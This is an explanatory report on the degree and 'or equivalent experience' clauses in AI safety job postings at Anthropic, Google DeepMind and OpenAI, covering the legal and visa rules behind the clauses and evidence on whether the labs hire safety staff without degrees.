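# Degree "or equivalent experience" clauses in frontier AI lab safety job postings

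## What do the postings say about degrees?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are three of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They employ people whose main job is to reduce the harm these models might do. Many postings for these safety roles list a degree but accept experience instead, using an equivalence clause such as "or equivalent experience" or "or equivalent practical experience". The labs vary the clause from job to job, sometimes leave it out, and nowhere define what counts as equivalent.

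Safety roles include research engineers, who mostly build and run experiments on models, research scientists, who choose the questions and lead the research, software engineers, and policy staff. Some labs use one title, member of technical staff, for both research engineers and research scientists. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, used that title for a safety opening (*Member of Technical Staff*, 2026). In April 2026 Anthropic's list of openings, *Join our team*, included a research scientist job in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and a software engineering job in Safeguards, the group that works against misuse of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026) was a policy opening in Washington.

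Where a degree appears in a posting affects how firm the requirement is. Google separates minimum qualifications, which an applicant must have, from preferred ones, which would help. Anthropic begins with a looser list headed "You may be a good fit if you" and puts its formal conditions on education, office attendance and visas in a "Logistics" section near the end. OpenAI usually has a single list, "You might thrive in this role if you", and no stated minimum. A PhD in OpenAI's list is therefore a weaker requirement, at least on paper, than a PhD among Google's minimum qualifications.

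### Four kinds of applicant

The same posting can apply very differently to four groups of people, but discussions of whether "you need a degree" for this work tend to combine them.

- People without a PhD may well have a bachelor's or a master's degree. A bachelor's-level requirement is no obstacle to them, clause or no clause.
- People without a machine learning background may have a doctorate in physics or law. What stops them is usually the experience a lab asks for.
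- People who taught themselves machine learning learned it outside a degree in the subject. A mathematician with a doctorate who picked it up from online courses belongs here, and meets a PhD requirement in mathematics or a related field.
- People without a degree hold no bachelor's or anything higher. They are the ones who cannot meet a bachelor's requirement except through the clause.

The groups overlap. A programmer who left university early and learned machine learning on the job has no PhD or other degree, but does have a machine learning background. An engineer with a bachelor's in computer science doesn't need the clause when a posting asks for a bachelor's degree, so that engineer's success isn't evidence that the clause works.

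### Two lines in one Anthropic posting

The clearest example of the puzzle is Anthropic's posting for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, as it stood on 12 March 2026. The job pays $350,000 to $500,000 a year and involves running experiments that help people understand and steer powerful models. Under "Candidates need not have", Anthropic lists "Formal certifications or education credentials", but under "Logistics" it requires "at least a Bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience". The London version of the posting had the same two lines in January.

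The easiest way to reconcile these lines is to read the equivalence clause literally. If experience can replace the degree, then the degree is not required, and the lines agree that an applicant needs either a degree or equivalent experience. This is probably the best reading, since it gives every word its ordinary meaning. But Anthropic does not say how many years or what type of work would count as equivalent.

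Another explanation is that different people wrote the two lines. The bachelor's sentence appears word for word in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, a job testing what models can do in cybersecurity, and *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, neither of which has the "need not have" list. So the bachelor's sentence looks like company boilerplate (a uniform minimum can have legal uses), and the line about credentials looks like the Alignment Science team's own. That would explain why the two lines fit together awkwardly, but an applicant still wouldn't know whose view prevails if a recruiter and the team disagree.

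It seems strained to read "education credentials" as meaning only those above a bachelor's, such as a doctorate, because a bachelor's degree is itself a formal education credential.

A reader could take the "need not have" list as encouragement and the Logistics line as the actual rule. This reading has some support, since the other item on the list is "100% of the skills needed to perform the job", and Anthropic also urges people to apply even if they do not meet every qualification. The wording alone cannot rule it out, but even on this reading, the Logistics line still contains the "or equivalent experience" clause.

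The rest of the posting is about experience. Anthropic wants significant software, machine learning or research engineering experience, some contribution to empirical AI research, and some familiarity with technical safety research, while having written papers is only an extra. The application form attached to Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* in May 2026 had no separate field for a degree, although the CV it asked for would normally show one. It also asked for three project ideas and a link to the applicant's most relevant piece of work. A person without a degree can answer these questions, but anyone who has never worked on an AI research project would struggle to.

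### The new wording of spring 2026

By 11 May Anthropic had replaced the bachelor's sentence with three lines. The minimum education became a bachelor's degree "or an equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience". The field of study had to be relevant to the role, but an applicant could now show this through coursework, training or work. Anthropic gave no figure for the years of experience, which would depend on the job's internal level. It kept the line about credentials, which still appeared on 10 July in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), the same job under a shorter title.

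Stored copies show that the Alignment Science posting changed some time between 12 March and 11 May. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team posting still had the old sentence on 27 March, and its posting for *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, a job researching ways to detect misuse, had the new lines by 18 April. Those two dates don't reliably narrow the range, because the Safeguards Labs posting was labelled "New" and Anthropic may have put the new text into new postings before updating older ones.

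The new wording changed quite a lot for people with a degree in an unrelated subject, including many self-taught people. Under the old sentence, a history graduate who had programmed for ten years had to rely on the clause because their bachelor's degree was not "in a related field". Under the new lines, the history degree meets the education minimum, and the programming meets the requirement on field of study.

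People without a degree gain less, because the old clause already covered them. The word "combination" does make it clearer that two years of university, a training programme and some time in a job can count together. The "and/or" means that experience alone may still be enough.

Anthropic's line on years leaves open whether work experience offered in place of a degree also counts towards the level of the job. If it doesn't, an applicant without a degree needs more experience than a graduate to get the same position. This matters in practice for Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025). Its version of 21 August 2026 includes both the new standard lines and, in the "good fit" list, at least four years of engineering or applied research.

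None of these conditions apply to the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays people to do four months of supervised research. The program's July 2026 page (Anthropic, 2026) reprints the standard lines under a notice that they "do NOT apply" to fellows, and offers funding and mentorship "regardless of previous experience". Anthropic still looks for fluent Python and a strong background in computer science, mathematics, physics or a discipline that suits the fellow's research area. The exemption therefore covers only the formal minimum, and the standard lines apply again if a fellow later takes a full-time job.

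### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind includes more numbers in its requirements. Its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), posted for London on 23 July, advertises a job on the team that works on risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. The minimum requirements are a bachelor's degree in computer science or a related software field "or equivalent practical experience", three years of relevant work, and experience with research teams. Google DeepMind's posting of the same title for the United States, posted on 14 August, has the same minimum requirements.

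The three years may be in ordinary software development, and experience with safety research or training large models is preferred but not required. A software engineer with no machine learning background can therefore meet every stated minimum, as long as they have worked with researchers. For someone without a degree, it is again unclear whether the same experience can count twice, or whether the three years must be in addition to whatever replaced the degree.

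For scientist roles, labs ask for a higher degree, a PhD, and usually keep the "or equivalent experience" clause. Google DeepMind asked for a PhD "or equivalent practical experience" in its December 2025 posting for *Research Scientist, Agentic Safety* and in a May 2026 posting for a scientist to work on the safety of its Gemini models.

The "or equivalent experience" clause, however, applies only to the requirement it is attached to. Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) has the usual requirement of a PhD or equivalent practical experience, then also requires six years in machine learning and language modelling and at least one publication in the field's journals or conferences. The publication requirement has no such clause, so a candidate who qualifies through practical experience instead of a PhD must still have published.

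Similarly, for *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research, DeepMind* (2026), a job studying how AGI might affect society, Google asks for a PhD in law, philosophy, sociology or one of several other subjects, or practical experience instead. But it also asks for two years of research in machine learning or AI, and two more in an area such as law or economics, so a law professor with a PhD who has never worked on AI would not qualify.

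Google DeepMind's wording for this line of work has changed over time. In April 2025 it accepted a doctorate "or similar experience working in industry". By December 2025, its *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* posting had a PhD line with no equivalent-experience clause. The clause was back in June 2026. Drafting habits could explain these differences equally as well as changes in policy.

Google apparently doesn't attach the "or equivalent experience" clause to every posting. Google DeepMind's *Materials Laboratory Scientist, Thin Films, DeepMind*, which is not a safety role, requires a PhD in physics, materials science, electrical engineering or "a related field", plus five years of work with thin films. "A related field" allows other subjects, but applicants still need a doctorate. One posting from a chemistry-heavy laboratory is weak evidence, but it suggests that the clause in the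 safety postings is more than boilerplate.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's wording varies between postings. In the 18 November 2026 version of *Researcher, Alignment*, OpenAI asks for a PhD "or equivalent experience in research" in computer science, cognitive science or a similar field. This is narrower than Google's "practical" experience, because ten years of building ordinary software is plainly practical but much harder to present as research. In June, OpenAI used the broader "PhD or equivalent experience" in a posting for a researcher on safety and privacy.

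Two other postings have no education line. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*, from June 2026, asks for hands-on experience with large models and a strong record of technical problem solving, and gives competitive programming and maths contests as examples. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, from September, tells applicants that they "don't need prior safety or alignment experience", but it expects proven strength in engineering or quantitative research and a good feel for how the most advanced models work. That opens the job to machine learning people from outside safety, but not necessarily to people from outside machine learning.

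OpenAI states no degree requirement for these two jobs, but a reviewer can still give weight to a degree on a CV.

OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training*, from October 2026, by contrast has no clause for people without a degree. OpenAI wants "a Ph.D. or other degree" in machine learning, computer science or a closely related subject, and at least four years in AI safety. A bachelor's is enough. The line is in a "might thrive" list, so strictly speaking it describes a good candidate rather than setting a requirement. In OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, as a job board reproduced it in May, a PhD, a master's or equivalent experience is only nice to have.

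### Does the job title settle the degree?

The table compares the main postings. Each date is for the version of the posting described. In the years column, "none stated" means the lab gives no number.

| Lab | Role | Date | Degree | Equivalence clause | Years required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Engineer / scientist, Alignment Science | March 2026 | Bachelor's | "or equivalent experience" | None stated |
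| Anthropic | Same role | May 2026 | Bachelor's | Equivalent mix of education, training and/or experience | Depends on job level |
| Anthropic | ML/research engineer, Safeguards | August 2026 | Bachelor's | Same as May | 4+, in "good fit" list |
| Google DeepMind | Research engineer, AGI safety | July 2026 | Bachelor's | "or equivalent practical experience" | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Research scientist, Post-AGI | June 2026 | PhD | "or equivalent practical experience" | 2 in AI, 2 in a social field |
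| Google DeepMind | Senior staff scientist, Gemini safety | June 2026 | PhD | "or equivalent practical experience" | 6, plus a publication |
| Google DeepMind | Materials scientist (not safety) | April 2026 | PhD | None | 5 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, Alignment Science | June 2026 | None stated | None | None stated |
| OpenAI | Researcher, Agent Safety | September 2026 | None stated | None | None stated |
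| OpenAI | Researcher, Robustness | October 2026 | PhD "or other degree" | None | 4+ |
| OpenAI | Researcher, Alignment | November 2026 | PhD | "or equivalent experience in research" | None stated |

Among these postings, only Google DeepMind's follow the common rule of thumb that engineers need a bachelor's and scientists need a PhD. Even there, the two roles are not sharply separated, since the London engineer posting mentions openings for both research scientists and software engineers, "depending on your background". Anthropic asked its interpretability scientists for no more than a bachelor's or equivalent experience, together with a strong record of research in any field. At OpenAI, the rule can understate what engineers need. The November alignment posting covers both research engineers and research scientists, so an engineer with a bachelor's has to rely on the "equivalent experience"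 clause there, but would meet the education minimum at the other two labs without it.

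## Why do employers write the clause, and does it change who is hired?

The labs don't explain the equivalence clause in their postings. Habit is probably the main reason for it, since almost every Google and Anthropic posting includes it. The labs may also want more applicants and be cautious about discrimination law, and immigration law might explain some of the phrasing. Research on other employers suggests that rewording a posting changes hiring only a little.

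### A company template

Seeker, whose website matches CVs to vacancies, found that 98.1% of Google's 7,161 open postings in August 2026 named an academic qualification, and that 97.3% of those also offered an alternative (*Only 193 of Google's 7,161 Open Jobs Actually Require a Degree*, 2026). It also found that 91.5% of 47 Anthropic postings that October allowed equivalent experience as an alternative.

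The Google figure covers the whole company, so Google DeepMind's thin-films posting, which simply requires a PhD, looks like a rare exception, and the clause in Google's safety postings is poor evidence of what the safety teams think about degrees. Not every technical employer routinely includes the clause. Seeker classed 77.4% of SpaceX's postings as requiring a degree with no alternative, which is an upper bound because its software misses some phrasings of the clause.

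### A wider pool of applicants

The clause is easy to add, and it may attract good candidates who would otherwise not apply. In *The Emerging Degree Reset*, Fuller, Langer, Nitschke and colleagues (2022) linked the decline in US degree requirements between 2017 and 2019 partly to a shortage of workers with digital and technical skills. They also found that employers who dropped the degree asked for more specific skills instead, especially social ones such as communication, and concluded that employers had been using the degree as a proxy for those skills.

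The labs' postings have a similar trade-off. They accept experience but describe in some detail what it should be. But the decline in degree requirements that Fuller and colleagues measured was mostly in middle-skill jobs. For IT project managers, the share of postings requiring a degree fell only from 92% to 91%.

### Legal caution about degree requirements

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a power company that required a high school diploma, and later test scores, for its better jobs. According to the opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Duke Power had never studied whether the diploma predicted good work, and employees without one were doing their jobs satisfactorily.

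The Court held that if a requirement disproportionately shuts out a racial group, the employer has to show that it relates to the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. This is the disparate-impact rule. The Court also warned against "using diplomas or degrees as fixed measures of capability", though the case did not involve college degrees.

An equivalence clause makes such a claim harder to bring, because the posting no longer excludes someone who learned the work another way. But a lab may not need much of that protection, since courts have been more lenient about requirements for highly skilled jobs. In *Spurlock v. United Airlines* (1972), a federal appeals court let the airline require a degree of its flight officers.

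Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices. The administration is also trying to end the annual reports in which large employers give the EEOC their workforce demographics, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Without those reports, disparities would be harder to find.

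The rule is still law because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and workers can still sue under it. A cautious company lawyer would therefore keep the clause. But fear of the EEOC probably isn't why Anthropic broadened its wording in spring 2026, when enforcement was declining.

### The H-1B visa and the three-for-one rule

For people who need a US visa, "equivalent" has a second, much stricter meaning. For an H-1B, the usual US work visa for graduate-level jobs, the employer has to show US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) that the job normally needs at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field, and that the worker has such a degree or its equivalent.

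The federal regulation, 8 CFR 214.2(h)(4)(iii)(D), defines equivalence as knowledge, competence and practice in the occupation equal to those of a person with the degree. One way to prove this is an evaluation from a college official with authority to grant credit for work experience, according to MyAttorneyUSA, an immigration law website. Others include recognised college-level exams and certification by a professional association.

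USCIS can also decide the matter itself, and it then counts three years of specialised training or work for each year of college the person lacks. For a standard four-year degree the sum is simple:

- Someone with no college at all lacks four years, and needs 4 × 3 = 12 years of specialised work.
- Someone who left after two years of college lacks two, and needs 2 × 3 = 6.

The years of work must also have involved applying specialised knowledge, in theory and in practice, alongside colleagues who hold the degree or its equivalent. The worker also needs evidence of recognition as an expert, such as statements from two authorities in the field. A person who started specialised work at 18 could not reach twelve years before turning 30.

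Applicants cannot simply hire a consultant to calculate whether their experience equals a degree. According to The Insightful Immigration Blog, the USCIS appeals office has criticised private evaluators for using the three-for-one ratio, which the regulation reserves for the agency's own decisions.

Higher degrees have different rules. According to 2016 slides from the American Immigration Lawyers Association, a bachelor's degree followed by at least five years' experience in the specialty is equivalent to a master's, but no amount of experience can replace a doctorate if the specialty requires one. The doctorate rule may matter less than it seems for research scientists, because a lab that advertises for a "PhD or equivalent experience" has already accepted that people can do the job without a doctorate.

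A lab may therefore consider someone qualified who doesn't meet the visa requirements. A hiring manager might consider four years of excellent research as good as a bachelor's degree, but under the three-for-one rule those four years replace only one year and four months of college. This is a serious obstacle for a foreign applicant without a degree, but not for a physicist with a doctorate and no formal training in machine learning, provided the lab can show that physics is relevant to the job.

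The clause can hurt an H-1B petition. In *Matter of D.C.H-C-, Inc* the employer asked for a bachelor's in education, social sciences or a related field, "or the equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience", and added that some positions required a bachelor's as a minimum. Under the decision, this was not enough on its own to show that the job needed a specialised degree. The breadth of the subjects may have mattered as much as the clause, but an employer thinking only of H-1B petitions would have reason to write a narrower requirement.

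### The green-card rule and Anthropic's wording

The rules for permanent residence (the green card) are the part of the law closest to Anthropic's 2026 text. An employer usually must first test the job market and satisfy the Department of Labor that no qualified US worker is available. Under 20 CFR 656.17(h)(4), the employer may list alternative job requirements if they are substantially equivalent to the main ones.

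If the foreign worker already works for the employer and qualifies only through the alternative requirement, the application must also state that any suitable combination of education, training or experience is acceptable. Suppose a lab requires a bachelor's degree or, as an alternative, a number of years of experience, and it wants to sponsor an engineer who has no degree. Without that statement, the lab could set an alternative that fits its own engineer and turn away an American with a different but equally good background.

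Lawyers call this sentence "Kellogg language", after a 1998 decision that *Matter of M-1-, Inc* cites in explaining the rule. In 2019 the Labor Department's appeals board also accepted similar wording, according to Mondaq's *BALCA Approval of Equivalency Language Is a Double Edged Sword*. The employer would take any combination of education, training and/or experience equivalent to a bachelor's degree. An official had refused the application because the employer had not specified the exact combination, and the board reversed that decision.

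Anthropic's new minimum, a bachelor's degree "or an equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience", is very like that wording. Immigration lawyers may have written it, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic does not explain the change in its postings, and the regulation concerns what an employer tells the Department of Labor, not what it puts in every public advert. The employer in *D.C.H-C-* also used almost the same phrase for jobs in education and social science, which suggests that it is common personnel language.

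Kellogg language also doesn't substitute for a degree later in the process. According to Mondaq, the wording the board accepted does not support a petition in the second-preference category for jobs requiring an advanced degree, meaning a master's or a bachelor's plus five years of experience. Someone without a bachelor's would normally use the third-preference category for skilled workers, which covers jobs that require at least two years of training or experience.

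### Visas that do not depend on a degree

The O-1A visa, for people of "extraordinary ability" in science, education, business or athletics, does not require a degree (8 CFR 214.2(o)). The applicant needs a major international award or at least three of eight kinds of evidence, which include original contributions of major significance, scholarly articles, judging others' work and a high salary. A self-taught researcher with influential papers and experience reviewing for conferences might qualify, but a capable software engineer with no public record would struggle to, even if a lab wanted to hire them.

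The main British visa routes are easier than the American ones for people without degrees. Since July 2025 the Skilled Worker visa has generally required a graduate-level job, but this refers to the difficulty of the job, and the worker doesn't need to hold a degree. The employer must be a licensed sponsor and pay at least the minimum salary. The Global Talent visa depends mainly on an endorsement of the applicant's record or on a listed prize, and has no general degree requirement. A foreign applicant without a degree may therefore find it easier to get a visa for a London job at Google DeepMind or Anthropic than for the same job in San Francisco.

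### What happens when employers drop the degree

The best-known evidence on hiring is *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), a study by Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. It used 316 million online job postings to track "roles", each defined as one occupation at one large employer. Between 2014 and 2023, employers dropped a degree requirement from about 27,000 of these roles.

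Sigelman and colleagues used a database of 65 million career histories to see who was hired into 11,332 roles before and after firms dropped the degree requirement. They compared these roles with similar ones at similar firms. After a firm dropped the requirement, the share of new hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points on average. Because few roles had changed, they estimated that this created about 97,000 extra opportunities a year for workers without degrees, out of 77 million hires.

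The average hides large differences between firms:

- 37% made a lasting change, and hired on average 18% more workers without degrees into the roles concerned. Apple was among them.
- 45% changed "in name only", with little difference in hiring. Technology firms were overrepresented here, and Amazon and Oracle were examples.
- 18% made early gains and then went back to their old pattern.

The "in name only" label is a bit harsh on those firms. They started with a somewhat larger share of hires without degrees, so some may already have been hiring most of the suitable people they could find.

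Later research mostly agrees that changing the posting does little by itself. *Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026), a study of more than 1,000 large US employers, found that removing degree requirements was associated with a rise of only two percentage points in the share of hires holding non-degree credentials, such as cloud-computing certificates. This is different from the share of hires without degrees, since many people have both. It also found that technology companies rarely ask for such credentials in postings but are the most likely of the five sectors compared to hire people who have them. A technology company's postings can therefore be stricter than its actual hiring, as well as more generous.

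Employers have not moved steadily away from degrees. BestColleges' *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College* found that 23% of 2,000 US employers surveyed in 2026 had removed degree requirements from some roles in the past three years. Yet Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of US jobs requiring at least a bachelor's rose from 16.6% in November 2023 to 19.3% in November 2025, partly because requirements rose within occupations. Both can be true, since a firm may drop the requirement for a few roles and add it for others. Lightcast's *Degree Requirements are Dropping—But They’re Still Higher for AI Jobs* found that postings asking for AI skills require degrees more often than other postings in almost every field.

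None of this research isolates the equivalence clause. Sigelman and colleagues studied employers that removed a degree requirement, whereas the labs keep the degree and add an alternative. The study also does not explain how it counted postings that asked for a "bachelor's degree or equivalent experience". If it counted them as requiring a degree, its data would show no change when a firm added the clause.

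My best guess is that adding a clause has a smaller effect than deleting the requirement, because the degree is still the standard that experience has to match. This fits the explanation that Sigelman and colleagues give for the small average effect they found. A hiring manager chooses between actual candidates, often under pressure to fill the post, and may still treat a degree as a sign of lower risk when the job doesn't require one. Managers should rely less on degrees where candidates can show them relevant work, as Anthropic's application form for Alignment Science asks candidates to do.

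## Have the labs hired safety staff without the degree?

Yes, the labs have hired many people without a PhD for technical work, including safety research, and at least a few people with no degree. The evidence on people with no degree is thin. Anthropic's careers page mentions "plenty" of them without giving a number, an early staff count includes one, and there are some individual stories. None of this shows how often applicants without a degree are hired.

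### What Anthropic says about its staff

Anthropic's own account deserves the most weight because the company knows who works there. According to its careers page as of November 2026, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the technical staff had no machine learning experience before they joined. About half have PhDs, and "plenty of brilliant colleagues never went to college".

The PhD figure shows that Anthropic has given many technical jobs to people without doctorates, though nearly all of them may have a bachelor's degree. The half without PhDs may not be the same people as the half without machine learning experience.

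Only the remark about college concerns people without a degree, and Anthropic gives no number for it. The "colleagues" could include people in sales or operations as well as engineers, and Anthropic doesn't count safety staff separately on the page. But "never went to college" leaves out anyone who started university and dropped out, so the number of staff without a degree is at least as large as the number who never went.

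In July 2025, on the equivalent page, *Join the team*, Anthropic referred to "several" such colleagues instead of "plenty". The difference might reflect new hires or just a rewrite. Anthropic has also grown very quickly, so the number of employees who never went to college could have risen while their share of staff stayed the same or fell.

It's reasonable to believe that some Anthropic staff never went to college, as its careers page indicates. The page is meant to attract applicants, which gives Anthropic a reason to make its staff sound varied, but employees would easily notice a false statement. It's unknown how many staff never went to college or which jobs they hold.

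### Anthropic when it had 24 technical staff

When Anthropic had 24 technical staff, an employee looked at their backgrounds and found that 12 had PhDs: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None were in machine learning, although Anthropic later hired two people with machine learning PhDs. Among the other 12, computer science graduates were the largest group, and one person had a GED, a US certificate equivalent to a high school diploma.

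One person in 24 is about 4%, but that figure shouldn't be treated as a hiring rate. The employee didn't say whether the person with the GED was a founder or had applied for a job. The count is more useful as evidence about technical staff from outside machine learning, who in Anthropic's early days were typically physicists with doctorates.

Anthropic was short of engineers in 2021. Jones (2021), writing from inside the company, reported in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that every engineer there had been a great software engineer before moving into AI safety. The only hard requirements, in Jones's view, were being a great software engineer and being easy to get on with. Other skills were nice to have, including experience with large computing systems and the ability to read machine learning papers, but several engineers had only one of these extras or none.

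Jones does not mention degrees. The test Jones suggested was whether a person could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one. Passing that test requires programming experience but not a degree. Jones wrote this when Anthropic was a small company with few suitable applicants, so it is weak evidence about hiring in 2026.

### Do half of the staff have PhDs, or one in seven?

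A much larger analysis seems to contradict the careers page. In June 2026 Sebastian Cuadros, talent lead at the recruiting firm Fonzi AI, examined the LinkedIn profiles of 1,680 Anthropic engineers. *Anthropic's Talent Profile*, SuanNi's summary of the analysis, reports that only 13.7% of them, about 230 people, had PhDs.

Another recruiter got a figure close to Anthropic's. discovr's *Anthropic London Research Engineering Talent Map* (December 2025), which covers candidates for jobs such as Alignment Science, also used LinkedIn data. It put the share of PhD holders among 61 current Anthropic research engineering staff at 45.9%.

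| Source | Date | Staff covered | With PhDs | Without a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employee's count | Company's early days | 24 technical staff | 50% | One person with a GED |
| discovr | December 2025 | 61 in research engineering | 45.9% | No figure |
| SuanNi, on Cuadros's analysis | June 2026 | 1,680 engineers | 13.7% | No figure |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Technical staff, no total given | About half | "Plenty" never went to college |

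Much of the gap probably comes from the different work the two groups do. Cuadros looked at engineers across the company, many of whom build databases, security systems and other infrastructure. Only 3.3% listed experience with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models to behave as people want. The 61 people in discovr's sample work much closer to research, where doctorates are more common.

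But this can't easily explain the whole gap. Suppose that Cuadros's figures are right and that every technical employee missing from the analysis has a PhD. There would still have to be 1,220 of these people for the overall share to reach half:

(230 + 1,220) / (1,680 + 1,220) = 1,450 / 2,900 = 50%

If some of the missing staff have no PhD, there would have to be even more missing staff, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. Some people leave a degree off their LinkedIn profile or don't have a profile. Cuadros also works for a firm that recruits engineers, and may have chosen job titles that favour them.

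Anthropic's figure may be out of date. It was half when the company had 24 technical staff, and about half in both July 2025 and November 2026. But by Cuadros's count, Anthropic hired 686 engineers in 2025 and another 455 by June 2026. The share may have stayed the same through that hiring, or nobody may have recalculated it.

For safety research, discovr's 46% is probably the better guide, despite the small sample. For engineering at Anthropic in general, a PhD looks unusual.

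Neither recruiter says much about people who have no degree. SuanNi reports that most of the engineers have a bachelor's or a master's, so some may have neither, but gives no figure for them. LinkedIn is a poor source on them because an empty education section could mean that someone has no degree or that they never filled it in.

Recruiters may also make it harder for people without degrees to get noticed. Of the 94 candidates that discovr identified for Anthropic's London jobs, 84% had a master's degree or higher. A lab that finds staff through lists like this will rarely come across someone without a degree, even if its posting accepts equivalent experience.

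### Experience matters more than it used to

The engineers in Cuadros's analysis had a median of 12.2 years' work experience, and only 50 of the 1,680 (3%) had less than three years. This is encouraging for a self-taught programmer with a long career, but discouraging for someone with neither a degree nor much work experience.

PhDs were more common among the less experienced engineers. Of the 172 with under six years of experience, 19% had one. One explanation is that a doctorate makes up for limited work experience, whereas the equivalence clause lets experience make up for a missing degree. Another is that people who spend five years on a doctorate start work later.

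Anthropic has since confirmed that it is hiring a smaller share of beginners. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's own workforce, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that the share of junior technical positions fell as AI agents took on more of the work. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes figures from the full report, which show that junior staff have fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical employees since early 2025.

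These are shares of a growing total, so if Anthropic now hires three times as many technical staff, it still hires as many juniors as before. But in April 2026 about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers at Anthropic said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". He said experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work.

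None of these figures separate people with degrees from people without. Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise in a particular domain, which could help someone who has run projects independently. But an equivalence clause asks for experience, and a junior job is one of the main ways to get it. People without degrees may therefore lose more than graduates do when a lab stops hiring juniors, even if the lab treats both groups identically.

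### How DeepMind applied its clause to scientists

The most direct evidence of how a lab has used the clause is an April 2022 online discussion about whether safety labs hire self-taught machine learning engineers. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, said he understood that DeepMind did not hire people without PhDs as research scientists. Rohin Shah, who worked on safety at DeepMind, replied that this was "Basically true", but that the written requirement was a PhD in a technical field "or equivalent practical experience".

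DeepMind had the clause in 2022, but Shah, one of its safety researchers, thought it made almost no difference to who became a scientist. Shah said "basically," so there may have been exceptions, and was describing an impression, not hiring records. Still, this is good evidence that a lab can include the clause for years while rarely hiring anyone through it.

By contrast, Shah thought DeepMind would be perfectly happy to hire self-taught people as research engineers, and that its interviews tested skills rather than credentials. But Shah admitted that DeepMind had too many applicants to interview them all, so it might have been rejecting self-taught people before they could show their skills. A recommendation from someone like Shah or a good enough piece of public work would get a person an interview. Shah's example of such work was a single blog post by Matthew Rahtz.

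In the same discussion, Shlegeris believed DeepMind restricted its research engineers more than other labs did. Shah disagreed, and knew of two research engineers on safety work who were leading projects at the time.

Elizabeth Barnes, who had spent time at DeepMind, sided with Shlegeris. She knew research engineers there who had struggled to lead projects because of their job title. She also knew someone without a PhD who left Google Brain, at the time a separate Google lab, partly because it was restrictive, and went on to lead a team at OpenAI or Anthropic. Barnes had bad experiences of her own at DeepMind, ostensibly because she had no PhD, but she acknowledged that a lack of research ability could also explain them. She also knew of people without an undergraduate degree who had been hired by OpenAI or Anthropic, but she gave no names or numbers and didn't say whether they worked on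 safety.

Shah said this was because people with PhDs are usually better at leading research. If he assigned roles purely on merit, he would expect most leaders to have PhDs, and he expected the same pattern at OpenAI and Anthropic. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, replied that DeepMind could let some engineers lead projects and still restrict engineers more than other labs did. OpenAI had no official division between engineers and scientists, whereas DeepMind had separate career ladders with different expectations. Shah still thought a single job title would produce much the same results with the same people, because the scientists had more research experience.

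Shah may well be right that PhDs tend to build research skill, but a difference in averages doesn't explain why DeepMind would hire almost none of the people who gained the same skill elsewhere as scientists. The clause exists for those people. The career ladders could also cause some of the difference in skill, because engineers who get fewer chances to lead research get less practice at it. Settling this would require comparing people of similar ability with and without PhDs, and nobody in the discussion had the data to do that.

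DeepMind may apply the clause differently now. In a later discussion, another researcher thought that its PhD requirement had been "loosening a bit", but gave no examples. There is stronger evidence in the fact that Neel Nanda, who has no PhD, leads an interpretability team there, but his case doesn't show that DeepMind now often hires outside applicants as scientists through the clause.

### People who got in

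Chris Olah is the best-known safety researcher without a degree. He left university to help defend an acquaintance facing criminal charges, did machine learning research independently, and then got an internship at Google Brain. He later worked at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, and is known mainly for his work on interpretability.

Olah is self-taught and has no degree, so he is among the people who most need the clause. But his route had little to do with job postings. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company published, Olah recalls meeting Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, then postdocs, on a visit to the Bay Area when he was 19. He and Amodei later sat at neighbouring desks at Google Brain. People who have worked beside someone for a while can judge their ability without relying on a degree, whereas a recruiter reading a stranger's CV has much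 less evidence. Olah also co-founded Anthropic, so he isn't an example of the company hiring someone without a degree.

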